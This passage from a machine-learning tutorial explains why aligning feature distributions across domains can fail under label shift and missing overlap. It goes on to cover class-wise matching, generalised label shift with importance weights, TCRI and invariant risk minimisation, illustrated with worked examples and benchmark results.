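In that example, half the labels are 1 in each domain, so a better alignment could have avoided the failure, but no alignment can avoid it when label frequencies differ between domains.

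Suppose 50% of patients are ill in the source and 90% in the target. If φ(X) has the same distribution in both, then any predictor on top of it flags the same share of patients, q, in both. A predictor that flags 70% of patients where 50% are ill must be wrong about at least 20% of them. In general the error is at least the gap between the share flagged and the share ill, so

source error + target error ≥ |0.5 − q| + |0.9 − q| ≥ 0.4,

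whatever q is. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for demographic groups in place of domains, and show that the bound is tight.

In domain adaptation, most of this error tends to occur on the target, because only the source has labels to train on. If the source error is zero, q = 0.5 and the target error is at least 0.4. A model that predicted every patient was ill would have a target error of 0.1.

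Imperfect alignment weakens the bound but does not remove it. If the predictor flags patients at rates that differ by 0.1 between the domains, the same argument gives a total error of at least 0.3. The error can be zero in both domains only if the rates differ by the full 0.4, which requires the features to differ between domains too.

Zhao and colleagues prove a version that starts from the features themselves. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the number of bits that one draw reveals about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. Its square root, written d below, is a proper distance, so a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. With Ŷ for the prediction, the steps are:

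1. Go from the source labels to the target labels by way of the predictions: d(Y in source, Y in target) ≤ d(Y, Ŷ in source) + d(Ŷ in source, Ŷ in target) + d(Ŷ, Y in target).
2. The middle term is at most the distance between the two feature distributions, because processing the features cannot add information about the domain.
3. Each outer term is at most the square root of the error in that domain.
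4. For any two errors a and b, √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)).

Rearranging and squaring gives

source error + target error ≥ ½ × [d(labels) − d(features)]²,

provided the labels differ at least as much as the features do. For label frequencies of 0.5 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.147 bits. With perfectly aligned features the theorem therefore guarantees a total error of only about 0.07, against 0.4 from the counting argument. The loss comes mainly from the square roots in step 3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest. In their own counterexample it gives zero, because the label frequencies are equal, although the true total is 1. They also show that using a separate encoder for each domain does not avoid the bound, since only the resulting feature distributions matter.

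### Evidence from digit recognition

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images: MNIST and USPS, which contain handwriting, and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. The ten digits are not equally common in the three collections. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. (This is one reason to stop training early.)

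The decline fits the theory that differing label frequencies cause errors, but the encoder could also have been matching the wrong digits to each other, as in the counterexample. To test the role of label frequencies, Zhao and colleagues unbalanced the data. In one test they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS collection. In another they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros from the source. If the two digits were equally common to begin with, this would leave zeros as 23% of the source and 50% of the target, and aligned features would force a total error of at least 0.27. The decline was stronger in these tests, and much larger than the variation across five runs.

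*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* varies the label frequencies more gradually. The source is all of MNIST, and the target is MNIST with more and more digit classes removed. Every kind of target image also appears in the source, so ordinary training should do well, but DANN's target error rose steadily as classes were removed. In a harder version, the target was MNIST-M, which places the digits over colour photographs. There DANN helped when few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

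In a further test, the researchers froze DANN's features and fitted a new final predictor using target labels. It did almost as well as a model trained on target labels throughout, so the features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits. DANN failed because the predictor it had learned on the source gave the wrong answers for those features in the target, which is what a large λ* means.

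### Missing overlap and lost information

In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, no input that occurs in the target domain occurs in the source domain. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* shows with an example that this lack of overlap is a problem even if each input has the same correct label in both domains.

Suppose a photograph has two measurements between −1 and 1, one for brightness and one for signs of disease, and the patient is ill when the second is above 0. In the source clinic, ill patients always have dark photographs and healthy patients always have bright ones. In the target clinic, the reverse is true. Each measurement on its own is uniform between −1 and 1 in both clinics, so a representation that keeps just one of them, no matter which, is perfectly aligned and allows zero source error. But a predictor that learns from brightness in the source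 clinic is wrong about every target patient, while one that learns from signs of disease is right about all of them.

This is pure covariate shift, and a perfect invariant representation exists. But no method, including alignment, can find it from the source labels and unlabelled target photographs, because both explanations fit that data equally well.

Even with overlap, a predictor trained on the source can fail in the target, because φ usually discards information. Suppose φ gives two kinds of photograph, A and B, the same feature value. In both clinics, 90% of patients with photographs of kind A are ill, compared with 10% of those with kind B. If 80% of the source photographs with this feature value are of kind A, the chance of illness given the feature is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If only 20% are of kind A in the target, the chance is 26%. P(Y given φ(X)) therefore differs between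 the clinics even though P(Y given X) is the same, and a predictor trained on the source will estimate a 74% chance of illness in the target when the true chance is 26%. This can happen even if the feature value is equally common in both clinics.

An invertible φ avoids the problem because it never merges different inputs. However, it cannot increase the overlap between domains, and it keeps the irrelevant detail that the representation was partly meant to discard. One compromise is to add a loss for reconstructing the input from φ(X), which limits how much φ can discard.

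### When alignment can suffice

Zhao and colleagues partly defend alignment by proving a second upper bound, which replaces λ* with the average difference between the two domains' correct labelling rules. Under covariate shift that difference is zero, so matching distributions and a small source error are enough to guarantee a small target error. But the rules have to agree in the space where the matching takes place. In the brightness example they agree on the photographs but are exactly opposite on the aligned feature, so covariate shift in X is not sufficient.

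Overlap makes the defence stronger. Suppose that no kind of photograph is more than C times as common in the target as in the source. Under covariate shift, the chance of a mistake on a given photograph is the same in both domains, so

target error ≤ C × source error.

With C = 3 and a source error of 1%, the target error is at most 3%. This guarantee applies equally to training with alignment and to ordinary training, so alignment contributes nothing to it.

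Alignment helps more if φ(X) also keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y. P(Y given φ(X)) is then the same in both domains, so aligning P(φ(X)) makes the whole joint distribution of features and labels the same, and the target error equals the source error instead of being up to C times as large. Developers hope for this when they add the penalty, but it requires equal label frequencies. If the frequencies are 0.5 and 0.9, the source and target errors of aligned features must add up to at least 0.4, the difference between the frequencies. With C = 3, the source error therefore cannot be below 10%. A developer would at least notice that the source error stops falling, whereas without overlap it can reach zero while the target error is 40% or more.

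Alignment sometimes works well even when the domains don't overlap. MNIST and MNIST-M don't overlap, because MNIST images are plain digits without MNIST-M's coloured backgrounds. Earlier experiments cited in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* reached over 80% accuracy on MNIST-M by training with unlabelled target images, compared with over 55% from the source alone and over 95% with target labels. The digit classes are about equally common in both domains, and the network evidently matched each digit with itself more easily than with another, though the general theory does not explain why.

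### Limiting the encoder

In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) argue that whether invariance helps depends partly on how flexible the encoder is. They give a two-dimensional example in which label frequencies differ slightly between domains. The best linear encoder achieves the lowest possible target error but leaves a small mismatch between the domains. A flexible nonlinear encoder can remove the mismatch by aligning each class in one domain with the opposite class in the other. This reduces the training objective to zero, below the linear encoder's value, but gives a target error of 1, the worst possible.

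Their version of the bound adds a term for this, which measures how much more two encoders from the same class can disagree on the target than on the source when the same final predictor follows both. A more flexible encoder class makes alignment easier but increases this term. In experiments with DANN, target error first fell and then rose as the encoder got deeper. With too many layers, it was 19.8% above its best value when transferring from MNIST to MNIST-M, and 8.8% above when transferring from SVHN to MNIST. The depth of the final predictor had much less effect on target error, and encoder depth had much less effect on source accuracy.

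*On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* describes encoders that "over-match" the training domains, using a complicated map that happens to align them but breaks when the data shifts slightly. It proposes penalising encoders whose features change sharply with the input. The supporting bound multiplies the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest training domain by a sensitivity coefficient between 0 and 1. This supports the penalty less than it appears to, because the coefficient is exactly 1 for every non-constant deterministic encoder, so smoothness improves the bound only if the encoder adds random noise to its features.

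### Replacing exact alignment

Requiring equal distributions is too strict if the target only has to lie where the source has data. MMD can even be smaller when the source covers less of the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* compares two pairs of domains, and the source fully covers the target only in the first. MMD is smaller for the second pair, although only the first has enough overlap for reliable learning.

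*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) therefore replaces equality with a cap on how much more common any feature value may be in the target than in the source. There is no cap in the other direction, so the source may contain cases that the target lacks. With 50% ill in the source and 90% in the target, features that separate the classes perfectly make the ill patients' features 1.8 times as common in the target. A cap of 1.8 or more permits this, whereas exact alignment is a cap of 1 and forbids it. (Another option is to match features within each class after correcting for the label frequencies, as Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) do in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*.)

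More recent theory does not align the feature distributions at all. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, train in three stages. They first learn a representation from labelled source data, using an objective that favours statistical dependence on the label. They then train a classifier to distinguish source features from target features, and use its output to estimate how many times more common each feature value is in the target than in the source. Finally, they train the predictor on source examples weighted by those ratios, so a source patient whose features are twice as common in the target gets a weight of two. The weighted source loss then estimates the target loss without alignment.

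For this to work, the features must keep everything in X that helps to predict Y. The feature that merged photographs A and B would fail this test, because it gives the same value to cases with illness rates of 90% and 10%. Jiao and colleagues prove that, given covariate shift and overlap, a representation that passes the test in the source also passes it in the target, with the same P(Y given φ(X)) in both. Overlap is essential because it means the labelled source data covers every kind of case in the target.

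Weighting on features also requires less data than weighting on raw inputs. For example, with 100-dimensional inputs, a 5-dimensional representation and functions of equal smoothness (index 2 in the theorem), halving the bound on excess error takes about 23 times as many examples when weighting on features and 2⁵² times as many when weighting on raw inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. These figures assume that the representation has lost nothing relevant, which is hard to ensure in practice. On six datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants. None of the other three used an alignment penalty, so the comparison supports weighting on features over weighting on inputs or not weighting, but doesn't show whether it beats alignment.

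Weighting fails when the source and target overlap poorly, because a few source examples then receive enormous weights or some target cases have no matching source examples to weight. A method has to extrapolate to those unmatched cases from nearby source examples. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (2024) develops a measure of the difference between two domains that takes these nearby examples into account. The measure is designed to show when error shrinks with more source data, even if the source does not fully cover the target.

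Some models also transfer well without alignment or weighting. In contrastive pre-training, a network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar features, and different images different ones. *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022) finds that such networks adapt well to new domains even though their features still differ between domains. According to its theory, adaptation depends on how easily alterations such as cropping or recolouring turn an image into something resembling an image from the other domain. This must happen more easily between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The theory may explain why contrastive pre-training did poorly on the wildlife-camera photographs in WILDS.

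## Matching features within each class

Conditional invariance, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, requires the features φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment E within each class Y. This rules out alignments that match ill patients in one clinic with healthy patients in another, but allows illness rates to differ between clinics.

### The class-wise penalty

The penalty applies MMD to one class at a time:

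penalty = sum over classes y and pairs of domains (e, e′) of MMD²(features of class y in e, features of class y in e′).

Two classes and five hospitals give 20 terms. With a characteristic kernel, the population value is zero exactly when conditional invariance holds.

A short calculation shows how the marginal penalty differs. Suppose the features already satisfy conditional invariance, and a share p of patients is ill in one clinic and q in the other. Each clinic's mean embedding is then a weighted average of the same two class embeddings, so the clinics differ by (p − q)(μ_ill − μ_healthy), and

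marginal MMD² = (p − q)² × MMD²(ill, healthy).

If the feature is 3 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, the kernel width is 1, and the illness rates in the two domains are p = 50% and q = 90%, the marginal penalty is 0.16 × 1.98 = 0.32. The class-wise penalty is zero because each class has the same feature value in both domains. The encoder can't change p or q, so it can lower the marginal penalty only by making ill and healthy patients look more alike or by making patients of the same class look different across domains.

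### Rare classes and guessed labels

When every domain has labels, the main difficulty is that a batch contains few examples of each class. In the Thai data, 18% of photographs show retinopathy, so a batch of 32 has only about six with the disease. Using six examples per domain instead of 32 raises the upward error of the biased MMD estimate in the earlier calculation from 0.03 to 0.17. The unbiased estimate needs at least two images per class, but Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects, has 65 classes, so a batch of 64 images has only about one per class.

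One way to match features within each class is to train a single domain discriminator that receives the label along with the features, so that all classes share its weights. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* compares this method, conditional DANN, with ordinary DANN on unseen domains. Conditional DANN did better by an average of 1.1 percentage points on each of two image benchmarks and 0.2 on Office-Home.

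In domain adaptation, developers often replace the missing target labels with pseudo-labels, which are the model's own guesses. Even fairly accurate guesses can produce badly mixed groups. Suppose 90% of target patients are ill and the model correctly labels 90% of each class. The group it labels healthy then contains ill patients making up 9% of all target patients, and healthy patients making up another 9%. Half of this group is therefore ill, and the penalty pulls the features of the source's healthy patients towards those of the mixed group.

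Class-wise matching can also leave wrong pseudo-labels uncorrected. In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, where alignment reversed the target labels, the source classifier predicts 1 whenever φ(x) is above 1/2. Using those predictions as target labels makes each class match perfectly across domains. The class-wise penalty and the source error are both zero, yet every target prediction is wrong.

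### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid labelling individual target examples. They assume generalised label shift, meaning that some representation satisfies conditional invariance between the source and the target. Ordinary label shift is the special case φ(X) = X, which is much harder to satisfy. Computer-generated images of cars and photographs of cars have no pixels in common, but an encoder might still give them similar features. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) traces the assumption, which predates its name, to work from 2013 and to *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* by Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016).

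If the assumption holds, a predictor makes the same share of mistakes on ill patients in both domains, and the same share on healthy ones. Each domain's total error is an average of these class error rates, so neither can exceed the highest of them, and

source error + target error ≤ 2 × (highest class error rate in the source).

The right-hand side can be computed without target labels. If the model misclassifies at most 5% of each class in the source, its target error is also at most 5%, whatever the illness rate in the target.

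To train towards this, a developer needs one number per class, the importance weight

w(y) = P(Y = y) in the target / P(Y = y) in the source.

Under generalised label shift, weighting each source example by its class weight gives the source features the same overall distribution as the target features. A developer can therefore apply an existing alignment method to the weighted source examples.

### Estimating and using the weights

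The weights w come from the classifier's confusion matrix C, whose entry C(y, y′) is the share of source examples that belong to class y′ and are assigned to class y by the classifier. Let μ(y) be the share of target examples that it assigns to class y. If the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates in both domains, then μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ when C is invertible.

Take the earlier flu test (positive for 90% of people with flu and 10% of others), with the winter clinic, where half the patients have flu, as the source and the summer clinic, where 18% of tests are positive, as the target. The equations are

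0.45 × w(flu) + 0.05 × w(no flu) = 0.18,

0.05 × w(flu) + 0.45 × w(no flu) = 0.82,

and their solution is w(flu) = 0.2 and w(no flu) = 1.8. These are the true ratios, 10%/50% and 90%/50%. Counting positive tests as flu cases would have given 0.36 and 1.64.

The estimate is more sensitive to errors when the classifier separates the classes poorly. With this test, an error of two percentage points in the share of positives changes the estimated flu rate by 2.5 points. With a test that is positive for 55% of people with flu and 45% of the rest, the same error changes it by 20 points. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore look for weights that make Cw as close as possible to μ, instead of inverting the matrix. They require that no weight is negative and that the weighted source frequencies add up to one. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) treats the equations as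 constraints to calculate confidence intervals for the weights under ordinary label shift. These intervals are provably tighter than those from inversion-based methods.

During training, all weights start at 1. The program collects C and μ over each pass through the data, solves for new weights, and averages them equally with the old ones. In DANN, the weight multiplies each source example's term in the discriminator's loss. In MMD, it multiplies that example's contribution to the source mean embedding:

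‖(1/m) Σ w(yᵢ) ψ(φ(xᵢ)) − (1/n) Σ ψ(φ(xⱼ))‖²,

where i runs over source examples and j over target examples. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also give every class equal weight in the classification loss, because their guarantee depends on the worst class. The extra computation is negligible.

The method was tested on standard benchmarks, both unaltered and with 70% of the source examples removed from half the classes. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The digit tasks transfer between MNIST and USPS, and VisDA transfers from synthetic to real images.

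| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, classes removed | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, classes removed | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, classes removed | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

("Classes removed" means those classes were thinned to 30% of their examples.) The weights help a little when the class frequencies are similar and a lot when they differ, as the theory predicts. On Office-Home with thinned classes, plain DANN lost almost all its advantage over no adaptation. Weighted DANN beat plain DANN in all of a further 100 digit tasks with random subsets of classes, by 6.6 points on average. Nearly all of the benefit comes from weighting the alignment. On the thinned digits, using the true weights only in the discriminator's loss gave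 94.4% accuracy, while rebalancing only the classification loss gave 84.5%.

The accuracies are each run's best on the test data at any point in training. A developer without target labels couldn't identify that point. This probably inflates plain DANN's results most, because its accuracy falls as training continues.

*A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) extends the approach to a continuous label, the direction in which a person is looking. It models the distribution of directions as a truncated Gaussian and calculates a weight for each direction. If the target lacks some source classes, their weights should be zero. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction*, argue that simple reweighting then makes poor use of the labelled data and overfits the source, so they instead sample new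 labelled examples with the target's estimated class frequencies. In domain generalisation, there is no target data from which to estimate weights.

### A disease that looks different in two populations

Sometimes P(X given Y) changes in a way that no encoder can undo. Suppose small haemorrhages are visible in 90% of ill patients in one population but 50% in another, and in 10% of healthy patients in both. If half the patients in each population are ill, diagnosing by this sign is right 90% of the time in the first population and 70% in the second.

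A class-wise penalty removes the sign completely. Let a feature take some value with probability a when haemorrhages are present and b when they are absent. Conditional invariance among the ill requires

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.5a + 0.5b,

which holds only if a = b, so the feature has to ignore the haemorrhages. If the model has no other sign to use, accuracy drops to 50% in both populations.

Importance weighting fails here without any warning. In the second population, 30% of patients have the sign. Using the first population's confusion matrix, the method interprets this as a lower illness rate, which it estimates at 25% instead of 50%. After reweighting, 30% of source patients also have the sign, so the alignment is perfect even though both the weights and the assumption are wrong. Unlabelled data can't distinguish a rarer disease from one that shows the sign less often. *Robust Multi-Source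 Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* similarly questions whether, under generalised label shift, the data can identify a model that learns the weights and the representation together. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) warns more generally that applying adaptation algorithms blindly often makes performance worse.

The outcome is better if the disease has a different sign in each population. If it causes haemorrhages in one and pale deposits in the other, equally often, then an encoder that detects both kinds of lesion without distinguishing between them satisfies conditional invariance and remains useful.

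### Over-matching

Encoders can over-match the training domains even when the penalty works class by class. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* gives an example with a single input x. In the first domain, class A lies between 0 and 1 and class B between 1 and 2. In the second, class B lies between 3 and 4 and class A between 4 and 5. The encoder leaves the first domain alone and rearranges the second:

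φ(x) = x − 2 for x from 3 to 4,  and  φ(x) = 5 − x for x above 4.

If each class is uniform over its interval, the distribution of φ within each class is now the same in both domains. Predicting A when φ is below 1 and B when it is above 1 gives no errors in either domain.

If a test domain is the same as the second domain but with every input 0.2 lower, some of class A falls just below 4, where the encoder maps it to values near 2 and the model classifies it as B. Some of class B falls just below 3. If the rule x − 2 continues there, these inputs get features just below 1 and the model classifies them as A. The error is then 20%, although both the training loss and the class-wise penalty were zero.

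Only half of that error comes from over-matching. The simpler encoder φ(x) = 5 − x also matches both classes exactly throughout the second domain, and it has an error of 10% after the same shift. No fixed classifier that is perfect on the second domain can do better, because it has to switch from B to A at x = 4, and the shift moves some of class A below that point. If the inputs move up by 0.2 instead, both encoders have an error of 10%.

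The paper's smoothness penalty is the size of the encoder's Jacobian (the derivatives of the features with respect to the input), measured at artificial images made by mixing one image from each training domain. Adding it to conditional DANN raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 2.8 to 5.5 points, and adding it to ERM raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.6 points. ERM has no matching penalty that could cause over-matching, so part of the benefit must come from smoothness itself. Too strong a smoothness penalty lowered accuracy.

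### Target-conditioned representation independence

A different use of class-conditional independence separates two sets of learned features from each other. Salaudeen and Koyejo proposed target-conditioned representation independence (TCRI) in *Exploiting Causal Chains for Domain Generalization*. Their method learns general features φ_g(X), for use everywhere, and specific features φ_s(X), which may have a different relation to the label in each domain. It requires

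φ_g(X) ⊥ φ_s(X) | Y, within each domain.

Unlike conditional invariance, this allows a class's features to have different distributions in different domains.

In Colored MNIST, a standard test, the label indicates whether a digit is 5 or above, with 25% of labels flipped at random. The image's colour then depends on the label. Because shape influences colour only through the label, shape gives no further information about colour once the label is known. Separating shape and colour correctly therefore satisfies TCRI.

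Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, combine this condition with two others. The two sets of features must together keep all the information about the label, since otherwise φ_s could be constant and the independence trivial. φ_g(X) must also satisfy predictor invariance. Their argument runs as follows:

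1. Predictor invariance alone isn't enough, because a representation with only some of the label's causes can satisfy it and still fail when the missing causes shift.
2. Given the other two conditions, the causes must all lie in one set. Two causes of the same label generally become dependent once the label is known, so dividing them between the sets would violate independence.
3. Predictor invariance keeps the label's effects, such as colour, out of φ_g, because their relation to the label changes between domains.

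In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (2024), Salaudeen and Koyejo drop the penalty for predictor invariance. The training loss becomes

loss of a shared predictor on φ_g + loss of a separate predictor for each domain on φ_g and φ_s + β × HSIC(φ_g, φ_s) within each class,

averaged over domains, where β is the penalty coefficient. After training, only φ_g and the shared predictor remain in use.

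A weakness of the simplification is that the independence condition is symmetric, so it holds equally well if φ_g contains colour and φ_s contains shape. Only the shared predictor's loss can then distinguish the two assignments, and it may be lower for the wrong one. For example, if colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, a predictor using colour is right 85% of the time, against 75% for one using shape.

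In the experiments, the third domain reverses the colours, so they agree with the label only 10% of the time. Each domain serves in turn as the unseen one. ERM averaged 51.6% accuracy, with 10.0% in its worst domain, which means it relied on colour. TCRI averaged 59.6%, with 45.1% in its worst domain, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the requirement to keep all the information, TCRI's worst-domain accuracy was 27.7%.

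Part of TCRI's advantage comes from how the researchers chose among trained models. They chose TCRI models by how independent the two sets of features were on held-out training data, but chose the baselines by their accuracy on held-out training data, which favours models that use colour. When they chose models using labels from the test domain instead, TCRI's worst-domain accuracy rose to 65.7%. In the 2022 paper, the same change raised the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation from 10% to 51%.

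TCRI can also reduce accuracy when the new domain is easy. In a test where models classify subjects as urban or non-urban, the 2022 paper made artistic style misleading in two domains and used ordinary photographs as the third. A version of TCRI that penalises covariance instead of HSIC raised worst-domain accuracy from 31.2% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on the photographs was 65.0%, against 97.6% for ERM. The HSIC version reached only 35.1% in its worst domain. (The 2024 paper lists the covariance version's average and worst-domain scores under HSIC.) Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that TCRI loses accuracy when the new domains are similar to the training ones, and recommend it only where the new domains may differ a lot.

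## Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims for predictor invariance, which means that the same feature values lead to the same prediction in every domain. Unlike the MMD penalties, it doesn't push those values to be equally common across domains. The idea comes from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016.

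### Regressions that stay the same

Invariant causal prediction searches through subsets of the measured variables. It regresses Y on each subset separately in every domain and keeps the subset if the residuals (the regression's errors) have the same distribution in all domains. The reasoning is that the way Y's direct causes produce Y should stay the same when other things change, while the relation between Y and its effects often won't.

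*Invariant Risk Minimization* illustrates this with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²,

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

In one training domain σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. These are the best regression coefficients:

| Regression of Y on | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

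Only the regression on the cause is the same in both domains. ERM uses both variables but puts nearly all the weight on X₂, which follows Y closely during training. If something in a new domain sets X₂ to a million, ERM will predict a value close to a million whatever Y is.

Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ here, because the residuals have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A penalty on the marginal distribution would also reject it, because the variance of X₁ differs between domains. Invariant causal prediction also searches over subsets of variables, which becomes very slow when there are many and makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the diagnosis. IRM therefore learns features and requires only that the best predictor on top of them is the same in every domain.

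### A problem with two levels

IRM chooses the representation φ and the final predictor w together:

minimise  the sum over domains of the loss of w(φ(X)),

subject to  w having the lowest possible loss on φ(X) in each domain separately.

This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint for a single φ requires finding the best final predictor in every domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best predictor outputs the average label given the features. The constraint therefore holds when each feature value has the same average label in every domain where it occurs. This is equivalent to predictor invariance for a two-class label but weaker for a continuous one, because the spread around the average can still vary between domains, as it does for X₁.

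The constraint does not restrict the distribution of φ(X). One clinic can have ten times as many patients with damaged blood vessels as another if patients with that damage are equally likely to have the disease at both clinics.

### From IRM to IRMv1

To make the problem practical, *Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces the constraint with a penalty based on the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to w. If the loss is convex in w, this gradient is zero exactly when w is optimal. The gradient also avoids a discontinuity that arises when the penalty is the distance between w and each domain's own best predictor. Suppose φ multiplies X₂ by a small number c. The best predictor compensates with a weight proportional to 1/c, so the distance grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops suddenly at c = 0, the correct solution.

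Training could still cheat by shrinking the features and enlarging w to match, which lowers the gradient without changing any prediction. (MMD has a similar weakness.) The remedy is to fix w. For linear predictors, w can simply be the number 1, with φ(X) now standing for the model's whole output. The result is IRMv1:

minimise  the sum over domains of [loss of φ + λ × (derivative of the loss of w × φ with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

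Training does not change w. The derivative only measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that domain. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is the average of (φ(X) − Y) × φ(X).

For the predictor aX₁ + cX₂ in the regression example, the derivative is

σ²(a² + 2ac + 2c² − a − 2c) + c².

It can be zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and c² are both zero, which means that c = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Of these two solutions, a = 1 gives the lower loss, so two domains are enough to recover the causal regression.

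Squaring a noisy derivative estimated from a minibatch gives a result that is too high on average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* avoids this by multiplying the derivatives from two separate minibatches of the same domain.

### Colored MNIST

The paper's best-known experiment uses Colored MNIST, which Salaudeen and Koyejo later used to test TCRI. The experiment flips a quarter of the labels at random, and colour agrees with the resulting label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

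A model that classifies every digit correctly by shape still gets the flipped labels wrong, so it is right 75% of the time. A predictor can beat that only by using colour, whose relation to the label changes. Someone who knew that this relation would reverse in the test domain could reach 90% there.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
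| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect digit reader | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. IRMv1 came within about six points of the greyscale model, but its accuracy still fell by four points in the test domain, so it hadn't removed colour entirely. IRMv1's test accuracy is also somewhat optimistic. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that its settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by their accuracy on the test domain, while ERM's were not.

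Class-wise matching could in principle also solve this task, because the digits in each class have the same distribution in every domain. It would fail if one domain had more sevens and another had more nines, but IRM's constraint allows that difference.

### Errors that cancel out

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can do worse than ERM on a task very similar to Colored MNIST. They replace the image with two signals, shape and colour. The label and both signals each take the value +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

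Let a be the model's output when shape and colour are both +1, and b its output when shape is +1 and colour is −1, with the signs reversed when shape is −1. A model that ignores colour has a = b. If colour disagrees with the label at rate β, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) − a(0.9 − β) − b(β − 0.1).

For any given a and b, this is a straight line in β, so if it is zero in two domains, it is zero in all of them. Adding more domains therefore can't rule out any further solutions. The four solutions are a = b = 0, a = b = 0.8, and two that use colour. As λ grows, training favours whichever of the four has the lowest training loss.

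| Predictor | a | b | Loss, training domains | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True IRM (shape only) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does. In the first training domain, the correct outputs are 0.946 when the signals agree and 0.385 when they conflict. The IRMv1 solution is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. Multiplying both outputs by the same number can't correct both errors, and the errors cancel exactly in the derivative with respect to that number. True IRM would reject this solution because true IRM allows any final predictor, including one that corrects each output separately.

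Solving the same equations for other noise levels shows that the solutions that use colour exist only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 15% of the time. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so IRMv1 happens to avoid this failure there. The failure also depends on the training domains. IRMv1 would select the shape-only solution if colour disagreed with the label between 29% and 71% of the time on average.

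When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these rates, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, although the theory predicted it would do worse. The gap became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Sampling noise causes another problem. In an example with three domains and 25% label noise, IRMv1 with very large λ learns to use shape alone. But if the agreement rates change by half a percentage point or less, as they might in a finite sample, the only exact solution left is to output 0 for every input. In practice, λ must therefore be finite.

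### How many domains does IRM need?

Even the true IRM constraint can fail when there are too few domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others relate to it differently across domains.

Suppose half the patients in each of two hospitals are ill, and the photographs have two features of the second kind, brightness and tint, each with independent noise of variance 1. In hospital A, ill patients average 2 for brightness and 1 for tint. In hospital B, these averages are swapped. Healthy patients have the same averages as ill patients in their hospital, but with the signs reversed. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum averages 3 for ill patients and −3 for healthy ones in both hospitals, with noise of variance 2. The best predictor based on the sum is therefore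 the same in both hospitals.

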